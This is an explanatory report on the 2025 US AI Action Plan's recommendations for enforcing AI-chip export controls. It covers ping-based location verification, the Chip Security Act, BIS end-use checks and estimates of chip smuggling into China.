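# The 2025 US AI Action Plan's recommendations on enforcing AI-chip export controls

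## What the plan recommended and how it was received

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, setting out what federal agencies should do to keep the United States ahead in artificial intelligence. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a recap by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), three officials wrote the plan: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, the president's special advisor for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, in his second role as national security adviser. The plan has about a hundred recommendations under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

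The plan's last pillar includes three recommendations on enforcing export controls, which total about 150 words. The first is about checking where advanced AI chips are. The second would involve intelligence officials in enforcement and assign more inspectors to check buyers abroad. The third would extend controls to the parts of chipmaking machines.

### How chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US controls on exports of civilian goods with military uses, and licenses those exports. Its mission statement, which BIS (2026) prints under its press releases, includes both an effective export control system and "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". These goals can conflict when an American company wants to sell a leading product to a rival power.

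In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to export processors above certain performance thresholds to China, along with the machines for making advanced chips. It tightened the thresholds a year later, and the American chip designer Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker processor for the Chinese market. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licence requirements to most of the world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that the rule targeted the rerouting of chips to China through third countries.

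The Trump administration disliked the worldwide requirement, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would drop it. BIS also told companies that it now expected much more care from anyone trading in AI chips, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The requirement legally remained in place because a press release cannot repeal a rule. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export control official, told Tom's Hardware in *America's AI chip rules keep changing* that the administration was "just simply not enforcing" it.

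An AI chip changes hands many times. Nvidia or AMD designs it, a manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC makes it, and a company such as Dell or Super Micro builds it into a server. A distributor may buy the server and sell it to a reseller, who sells it to a data centre, which runs it for someone else. US export controls apply to each of these sales, but the designer usually doesn't know where the chip goes after the first or second.

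Diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a user or country for which BIS gave no licence, happens in that gap. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described the usual pattern to Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. It may send a handful of chips or 10,000 at a time, going straight into a data centre's racks. The company then disappears, so an inspector may find nobody at the declared address. The earlier sellers can all say, perhaps truthfully, that their own customer looked legitimate.

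### The three recommendations

The relevant headings on the White House's official page, *America's AI Action Plan*, are "Strengthen AI Compute Export Control Enforcement" and "Plug Loopholes in Existing Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls". ("Compute" means processing power.) AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text under these headings in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The exact wording matters because the verbs differ.

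The Commerce Department, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council lead the location item, working with industry. They are to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute", so that chips do not end up in "countries of concern". Because they only have to "explore" this, they could comply with some meetings and a memo, even if they conclude that the idea does not work. The word "existing" is important because it covers functions already inside chips that customers own, which a software update might switch on. The item includes no list of countries, no verification method and no procedure for when a chip is found in the wrong place or stops responding.

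Some readers thought the plan did more than it did. Defense One, in *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts, in the race* (2025), incorrectly reported that the plan "imposes tracking requirements for advanced chips".

The second item uses a firmer verb, "establish", and gives Commerce alone the lead in setting up a new effort with intelligence officials on chip enforcement worldwide. The effort "would" include monitoring technical developments in AI chips, so as to cover every country or region through which chips might be diverted. That monitoring "could then" support more end-use monitoring, which means checks that an exported item is with the declared user and serving the declared purpose. The priority is high-risk countries, especially those without an Export Control Officer, the BIS official who carries out such checks from a post abroad. The wording becomes more conditional with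 each step, and is most conditional for the checks that involve visiting a data centre. The item does not specify which intelligence agencies or countries would be involved, or how many officers or visits there would be.

The plan assigns the Commerce Department alone to "develop new export controls on semiconductor manufacturing sub-systems", the major working parts of chipmaking machines, such as the light source or vacuum system. Its stated reason is that the United States and its allies control the big machines but do not control many of their subsystems. This is the most definite of the three recommendations, because it would produce a regulation that anyone could look up. However, the plan does not specify which subsystems to control. In case allies that make competing subsystems decline to follow, a neighbouring section proposes "secondary tariffs" and the Foreign Direct Product Rule,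 which extends US controls to foreign-made goods produced with US technology.

Baker McKenzie told clients in *US* (2025) that the plan had no immediate legal effect and that agencies would have to act on each item separately. The three items set no deadline and provide no funding. However, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, Kratsios said he expected agencies to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, or by July 2026 at the latest.

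The plan's recommendations on enforcing chip export controls came with no executive order or deadline, unlike its policy of promoting AI exports. Trump signed three executive orders on the day of the plan's release. One dealt with data centre permits, one with "woke" AI in government, and one with selling American AI abroad. The order on selling AI abroad gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days, until 21 October 2025, to have an export promotion programme running.

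### First reactions

The plan's location-verification item found support in Congress. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had already introduced versions of the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location verification on controlled chips. Foster told Reuters (2025) that he was encouraged by the plan's language and wanted to see the technical details. A spokesman for Cotton called verification a vital part of the senator's bill. Reuters also noted that neither the bills nor the plan specified how the technology would work or how much it would add to the chips' price. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* observed that within two days Cotton was using the plan to promote his bill, which may have been the item's first practical effect.

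Trade-policy experts were less sure. Export Compliance Daily, in *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, ‘Creative’ Enforcement* (2025), reported the plan alongside specialists' warnings that a location mandate would be hard to implement and could push trading partners towards chips without the feature. ITIF, a Washington think tank, had held a public discussion of such a mandate a week before the plan's release. Its announcement, *Geofencing AI Chips* (2025), described the record of policy-driven features in chips as "checkered" and warned of a faster shift to non-US suppliers.

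The best evidence for that argument comes from China. In July 2025 the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing claims by American experts that such chips could report their location or be shut down remotely. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* treats this as an early example of the backlash, and expects suppliers in countries such as France, Germany and Israel to gain if buyers come to see American chips as instruments of enforcement. But the controls are meant to exclude China, and its regulators have their own reasons to frighten buyers away from Nvidia. Their reaction does not show whether a Malaysian or Emirati data centre would give up better chips over a location check. Transformer's reporting in 2025 put Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, far behind in both quality and scale.

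The chip industry objected to the bill more than to the plan. The Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that week, calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a technical feasibility review before any law. The plan's instruction to "explore" tracking was close to what they wanted. Nvidia's position was harder to reconcile with the plan. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said earlier in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. If so, the plan's enforcement section would have no problem to address. Transformer countered Huang's claim by citing the open sale of controlled Nvidia chips at a market in Shenzhen and a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth into China in three months.

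Think tanks mostly approved of the enforcement items but questioned how they would be funded. In *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated copy of the plan by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Caleb Withers called location verification "underexplored", and Geoff Gertz praised the intelligence item while urging the administration to keep pressing Congress for a larger BIS budget. According to CSET's recap, help from the intelligence agencies could offset the bureau's "notoriously slim budget" without a vote in Congress. That help would probably offset only part of the shortage, because intelligence can help BIS choose which warehouses to inspect, but someone still has to visit them. A House aide quoted in Transformer's weekly briefing also thought the bureau's computer systems were themselves a threat to national security.

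The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) considered enabling BIS to stop black-market sales to China critical to keeping the American lead. Ruby Scanlon of CNAS agreed that the recommendation on subsystems was logical, but she wanted a detailed study first and coordination with the other producing countries, since otherwise foreign competitors would take the sales.

The most useful criticism concerned the plan's lack of restrictions on cloud services that rent out chips across borders. Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* pointed out that a large cluster of Nvidia's newest chips can legally sit in Malaysia while companies elsewhere rent time on it. Every chip in the cluster would pass a location check.

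### Enforcing the controls while loosening them

A larger complaint was that the administration proposed to enforce export controls while it was loosening them. Critics made three points, which are not equally damaging.

The plan also called for exporting American hardware, models and software "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". This is consistent with keeping chips from adversaries, but it makes enforcement a bigger job. Chips reach China through third countries, and the plan would send many more chips to third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have to monitor them, was already underfunded in the view of its supporters.

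The administration's decisions on Nvidia's H20 chip were harder to explain. In the spring of 2025, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to ship the H20 to China. In July, about a week before the plan came out, the administration lifted that restriction as part of a trade arrangement with Beijing, and it later let Nvidia and AMD sell such chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue (Alvarez & Marsal, 2025). In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic quoted and agreed with the plan's line about denying adversaries advanced compute, and asked the administration to keep controls on the H20.

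On Anthropic's account, the administration had released a chip that China could not replace. Huawei's chips beat the H20 in raw computing power, but no Chinese chip matched its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory. Newer models gain a lot from the processing they do while answering a question, and memory bandwidth limits that processing. Huawei was also struggling to produce enough of its own chips.

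Allies also noticed the H20 approvals. Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks* (2025) appeared six days before the plan, and Gertz wrote afterwards that many partners were asking what the American strategy was. It was awkward for the United States to ask the Dutch or the Japanese to give up sales to China in the same month that it resumed its own.

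In January 2026 BIS eased its review of applications to sell some advanced chips to China and Macau. It had reviewed them under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse a license unless the applicant could justify one. It moved to case-by-case review for these chips, provided the exporter made certain certifications, according to Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The change applies only to exports from the United States, so it does not cover chips sent to China from another country or transferred within China.

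The conditions are substantial on paper. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) lists a 50% limit, meant to stop China from getting a disproportionate share of computing power, a ban on military and intelligence uses, and a duty on the Chinese importer to vet its own customers. The exporter must also confirm that no barred user will get access, even remotely or after the sale. Each condition adds something to verify in China, where verification is hardest. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded that selling the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, would in the short term help Chinese companies make up their shortage of compute for training frontier models.

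The AI Action Plan argues that if the United States does not meet the world's demand for AI, that would be "an unforced error, causing these countries to turn to our rivals". The reasoning is that countries that buy American technology will not come to depend on China's. This has some force for Indonesia or the Gulf states, but applying it to China also requires believing that a China dependent on the H20 chip is better than a China without it. Some officials "have been convinced" of this, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher* (2025). Winter-Levy also saw a simpler motive in Washington's desire for a trade deal and its fear that Beijing would cut off rare earths, which made new controls on chipmaking equipment unlikely for a while.

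The main question is whether buying American chips slows China's effort to make its own. Anthropic thought it would not. The limited evidence from 2025 tended to support that view. Chinese regulators publicly attacked the H20, and reports described plans to triple the country's output of AI chips in 2026. Legal sales do help enforcement by taking some customers away from smugglers. The effect is limited because the United States still barred the best chips from China, and those are the ones most worth smuggling.

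Winter-Levy doubted that the government wanted fewer controls and strict enforcement of the rest, though the two aims are compatible. He told Transformer that location verification makes sense only if the government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and "that context may not exist for much longer".

### The audit after one year

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, is the fullest public check on the plan. It counts 103 recommendations and gives their status on 27 August 2026. The administration had completed a public output for seven, partly implemented 54 and was working on nine. For the other 33, the Center found nothing the public could verify. By that count, the administration had at least partly implemented 59% of the recommendations, though much of the evidence consists of guidance, requests for information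 and programme announcements.

The audit's written assessment does not place the three export items in any of the four groups. Its pages on the third pillar cover the export promotion programme, its financing, diplomacy and the testing of AI models. According to its one sentence on chips, the administration had yet to make major revisions to the Biden-era controls on advanced semiconductors and chipmaking equipment. The January rule kept the licence requirement but improved the odds of getting a licence, so that statement seems accurate only if the requirement alone counts. It also suggests that the subsystem item had not been carried out, since new controls of that kind would be hard to miss. The lack of any mention is weaker evidence about the intelligence item, because cooperation with intelligence agencies could be well under way and leave no public trace.

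CSET's tracker (2025) records which agency is responsible for each provision, who supports it and what type of action it calls for. It does not record whether anyone has carried out the provisions, and its data stop at 6 November 2025.

The audit also predates the largest change to the chip rules since the plan. New BIS licence requirements took effect on 19 November 2026 for data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies and for advanced chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

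## Checking where AI chips are after export

A licence records a chip's intended destination. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where a chip ends up after the first export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Location verification covers any method of finding out where a chip is, from an inspector's visit to a signal from the chip itself. Much of the research concerns sending the chip a message and timing the reply.

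### How a ping limits a chip's distance

Ping-based location verification needs a trusted server at a known place and a secret key stored inside the chip. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the signature. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature identifies the chip, because no device without the key could produce it. It also shows that the chip replied after the message arrived, because nobody could have predicted the random number. The elapsed time then limits how far away the chip can be.

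Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a signal takes 10 ms to travel from a server to a chip and back, it has covered at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a server in Singapore. Replies within 10 ms are consistent with that claim. If someone had moved the chips to Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, a reply over fibre would take at least about 26 ms.

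Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables bend, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign, so a chip looks farther away than it is. Its owner can add more delay, but that would not help a smuggler make a chip in Shenzhen look as if it were in Malaysia, which would require a signal faster than light. Some links are faster than ordinary fibre, so a cautious regulator would calculate with the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. The 10 ms circle then grows to 1,500 km, and Shenzhen is still well outside it.

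So a fast reply is stronger evidence of a chip's location than a slow one. A chip that takes 40 ms to reply to Singapore could be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a bad connection. The servers also have to be near the places where the chips should be. A server in California couldn't confirm that a chip was in Malaysia rather than Shenzhen, because Shenzhen is closer to California. Locations near a border are also harder to verify. China is less than 200 km from Hanoi, so a server in Hanoi would need replies in under 2 ms to rule China out.

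*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), made an early case for the method. It found that timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls, which usually depend on the country a chip is in. IAPS estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to AI Frontiers, a firmware update could add location verification to chips already in use.

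The method has limits that better timing would not fix. It depends on the key staying secret, and Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract it. They propose recognising each chip by small quirks of its hardware instead, and they re-identified up to 100% of chips, though only in small tests. A ping also locates a chip only at the moment it replies, and a chip that is never connected to the internet never replies. Somebody then has to decide whether a missing reply means smuggling, a power cut or a customer keeping the chip offline as a precaution. That requires a record of where each chip should be, so IAPS suggested pairing the pings with a central chip registry.

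### CSET's comparison of methods

In October 2026 CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, in which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compare pings with the alternatives. Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The study covers five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings and "topology-based" methods, which estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

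The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. In a video inspection, for example, the people under suspicion may be holding the camera. A chip sent in by post shows that its owner could get hold of it, but gives little evidence of where it was running before.

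CSET compared the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert, but inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is probably because a server can ping thousands of chips for little more than the cost of pinging one, while every inspection requires someone to travel to the site.

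Detections per dollar, however, doesn't measure how much each detection proves. A chip that fails to reply gives BIS only a lead to follow up, while an inspector who finds an empty room has something closer to evidence. CSET therefore concluded that the most effective system would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections. Feldgoise also said that pings have "serious limitations", and that the added cost would deter some smugglers, though it is impossible to know exactly how much.

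### The Chip Security Act

Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, covered advanced AI chips and the computers containing them. It required "chip security mechanisms" before export, which according to CSIS could include export certificates, periodic check-ins with a server or software that authenticates the chip. By February 2026 the bill had 9 sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has an interest in the bill.

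The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. A chip security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the examples include "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Any one mechanism is enough. Within a year of enactment, the commerce secretary must require one for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. The May 2025 version had allowed 180 days.

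Supporters disagree about who would choose the mechanism. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, reads the text as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* makes the conservative case for the bill and treats the choice as the exporter's. Both could turn out to be right, because the text puts the duty on the secretary, who could name one method or publish a list for companies to pick from. CSET recommends a list, provided that everything on it meets CSET's four criteria.

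That proviso matters because the options range from pings down to attestations, in which a company declares where its chips are. A shell company set up to smuggle chips would sign a false one. The secretary could refuse attestations because the text requires "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted a chip. But a secretary who wanted to avoid a fight with the industry could accept them, citing words in the same sentence that limit the duty to what is "practicable", "feasible and appropriate".

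Rehman objects mainly to periodic inspections and to delay. Inspections should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear verification, because periodic ones give an owner time to move things before the inspectors arrive. Stronger mechanisms could be about four years away, since Commerce would have two years to assess them and two more to require them, and the wording of that provision has changed from "shall" to "may". The one-year deadline for basic mechanisms is easier to defend. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of methods that the United States could put in place in about a year.

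The committee made the bill tougher in one respect. The 2025 text would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, which a chip that merely stops responding does not provide. The March 2026 text directs Commerce to write a rule requiring a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted and is not repaired within a reasonable time. But the bill allows, and does not require, Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Without that record, Commerce would have trouble noticing chips that never checked in.

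### The route through the defence bill

Congress has passed the annual defence bill, the NDAA, every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. In July 2026 they moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills on China to the fiscal 2027 version, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. One was the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had succeeded in adding to the Senate's text that week, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The other was the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment.

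By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Negotiators then had to agree on a common text, with the approval of the committees responsible for each subject. In the Senate, export-control provisions needed the approval of the Banking Committee and its chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican. Scott backed the chip bills for the first time on 3 December 2026, according to a Politico story quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

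Scott's approval was the last one needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales to China of chips in the same class as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", in Faisal's summary. If that summary is accurate, the law would accept a type of method that CSET found insecure. The final text had not been published by 4 December, though Bloomberg expected it within days. If it becomes law that month with the committee's deadline unchanged, Commerce will have until December 2027.

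It is unclear whether President Trump supports the bills. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill. But Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argued in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump wanted more defence spending and money for the Iran war, and would have to sign almost anything that came with them. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%.

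### Feasibility, back doors and lost customers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Foster, who wants the bill to pass, told MIT Technology Review that people at Nvidia had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the account rests on Foster's word.

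Better evidence on location checks comes from Nvidia, which in December 2025 announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. It estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A ping relies on the same principle. A year after the announcement, the software covered more than 100,000 chips, so it is hard to call location checks untested, at least for Nvidia. They might still fail when a customer wants to hide a chip's location, and other chip designers may be less prepared.

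On 30 November 2026, the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. The records are meant to support BIS audits, and Nvidia said it would also keep checking customers' sites after shipment. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Bloomberg saw a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion.

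The requirement will help most with companies that have a reputation and a long-term need for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia can refuse to supply a neocloud that won't install the software, but it may never have heard of a shell company that a smuggler sets up to buy from a distributor.

In 2025, Nvidia had publicly argued against tracking on security grounds. Chinese regulators were already questioning the company over supposed back doors in the H20, and it promised "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A hidden function that lets one party control a chip might also let an attacker control it. Critics of the bill compared it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US encryption device with a built-in way for law enforcement to read messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that a location check does not decrypt anything and that the bill does not require kill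 switches. It added that companies would keep the location data to themselves unless they found signs of diversion or tampering.

The reply is right about the bill, since a server that times a signed number can estimate roughly where a chip is but can't control it. But Foster, the bill's sponsor, has said he intends to introduce a stricter one in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, verified before the chip could connect. That is much closer to the kill switch that Nvidia denied having, and it gives foreign buyers more reason to fear that tracking will lead to remote control.

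ITIF had warned that compulsory tracking could lead buyers to go elsewhere. John Villasenor, an engineering and law professor at UCLA, also thought it could backfire, according to Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025). In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argued that the bill was unworkable and badly timed, since Washington was negotiating AI deals country by country. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports location checks, argues that without them BIS must either restrict sales broadly, which sends buyers to Chinese suppliers, or approve more sales and accept smuggling. It argues that checks would let BIS safely approve more sales.

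The supporters have the stronger case for now, though the benefit depends on BIS easing licences for chips that it can locate. Countries outside China had few alternatives of similar quality, and a location check is a smaller burden than a refused licence. Nvidia itself has just imposed location checks, the supposed deterrent, on some of its foreign customers. It did so under heavy political pressure and only days ago, so the customers' reaction is still unknown. Beijing denounced the three bills in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains, but it has less leverage over Nvidia than in 2025 because Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China. Nvidia tells investors to expect no revenue there, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion in its latest quarter.

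### What the executive branch did

Soon after the plan's release, Kratsios of the White House science office told Bloomberg that officials were discussing both software and physical changes to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*. None of the three agencies the plan put in charge of location verification is known to have published a study, technical standard or rule on it since then.

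Reports of government "trackers" in AI chips refer to devices that US authorities secretly put in some shipments of AI servers, including products from Dell and Super Micro. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts how Reuters revealed this in August 2025. The devices went only into shipments already under investigation, to help build criminal cases, according to the Reuters text in Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. Police have used this technique for decades. It tracks particular suspicious shipments, whereas the features proposed in the plan are meant to locate any advanced chip, even long after it has been unpacked.

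BIS had already gone further in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created an authorisation for trusted data centre operators. Operators had to show they could verify that their chips had not left the approved country. The rule named delay-based location verification as one way to do so, as rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes. Two months before the Trump administration recommended exploring location verification in the plan, it announced that it would drop the rule.

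The November 2026 rule was an obvious opportunity to return to location checks, since BIS was adding licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries because of diversion. Yet BIS presented the rule as a measure on remote access, and Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes includes no duty to verify where chips are. BIS could still make location checks a condition of individual licences, and Nvidia's reference to BIS audits suggests that BIS inspectors already have some use for location records.

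## Intelligence support and end-use monitoring abroad

Officials still have to follow up on leads from location checks. The plan's second enforcement recommendation would use intelligence to direct BIS's inspections abroad, especially in risky countries where BIS has no Export Control Officer.

BIS was already doing some of this. According to Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise, it looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence from all sources, industry tips, companies' reports of their own violations and the results of checks abroad. The plan would add a dedicated effort on AI chips.

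### How an end-use check works

BIS can make two kinds of end-use check, according to the Commerce Department's inspector general (OIG, 2026). The first is a pre-licence check, made before BIS decides on a licence, to see whether the foreign buyer exists and has a plausible use for its order. The second is a post-shipment verification, in which an officer visits after delivery to see whether the item is there and being used for its declared purpose. A failed or inconclusive check can put the buyer on a watch list, cut off its access to American exports or lead to a criminal case, according to the findings of a House bill, as summarised on congress.wiki.

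BIS can run a pre-licence check only when there is a licence application. Until November 2026, it enforced no general licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia or Singapore, so it had no application to examine for most buyers there. It could still visit buyers after delivery, but by then the chips might have been moved elsewhere.

A visit also covers only one site on one day, and an officer who finds the chips there still cannot see who is renting them over the internet. Even a careful count can be inconclusive. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's inspectors catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage or on their way to a lawful site. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) allows for anything from none to all of them having reached China.

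BIS has few people to make these visits. According to the House bill, 11 Export Control Officers were working abroad in 2025, while Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that June that there were 12. They are based in cities such as Beijing, Hong Kong, Singapore, Dubai and Istanbul. One officer often covers several countries, and dozens of countries have none assigned. In fiscal 2024 the officers made over 1,400 checks in 60 countries, or roughly 130 each. BIS processed more than 45,000 licence applications in 2024, about 32 for every check. Under the bill, at least 20 officers would be posted to embassies and consulates in a five-year programme, according to congress.wiki (2025).

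A 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress every year on its end-use checks, as described in Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). The reports should at least make it easier to see whether the number of checks is rising.

In another audit, OIG (2026) reported that officers verify less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong. That figure covers all exports, so the rate for AI servers may differ, but it helps explain why the plan starts with intelligence. Suppose BIS visited 1% of chip shipments at random. A smuggling ring that sent 50 shipments would have about a 40% chance of at least one visit, and a ring that sent five would have a 5% chance. If better intelligence let BIS visit 10% of the rings' shipments, the larger ring would almost certainly get a visit, and the smaller one would have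 a 41% chance. The chance of catching either ring would be lower, because a visit may not uncover the smuggling.

### How many chips reach China

CSET's work on location verification cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The number appears to come from Epoch AI, whose median estimate is 466,000 chips, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Because some chips are much more powerful than others, Epoch AI also gives the total in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. The median is 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

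Epoch AI made two estimates and blended them. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared. Epoch reduced that total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, and got a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China, estimated at 38 to 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. Its median is 700,000.

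Most of the uncertainty comes from how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess, informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that journalists and investigators detect about a quarter of it. If they detect most of it, the true total is near the bottom of the range. The two estimates are also not fully independent, because some cases appear in both. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and possibly as few as 10,000. Epoch AI's median for that year is similar, at 169,000, but it used part of CNAS's method, so the agreement does little to confirm either figure.

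Customs records are a better check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs offices can record the same goods differently, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than $3 billion. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reports that the research group C4ADS also found signs of transshipment through Southeast Asia in trade data, and signs that Chinese universities had acquired restricted chips.

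Indictments and journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. In the largest case, public by April 2026, prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Prosecutors say the front company could not have stored or used everything it ordered. A visit might have revealed this. In a smaller case, the Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, counts 1,776 H100s that reached China.

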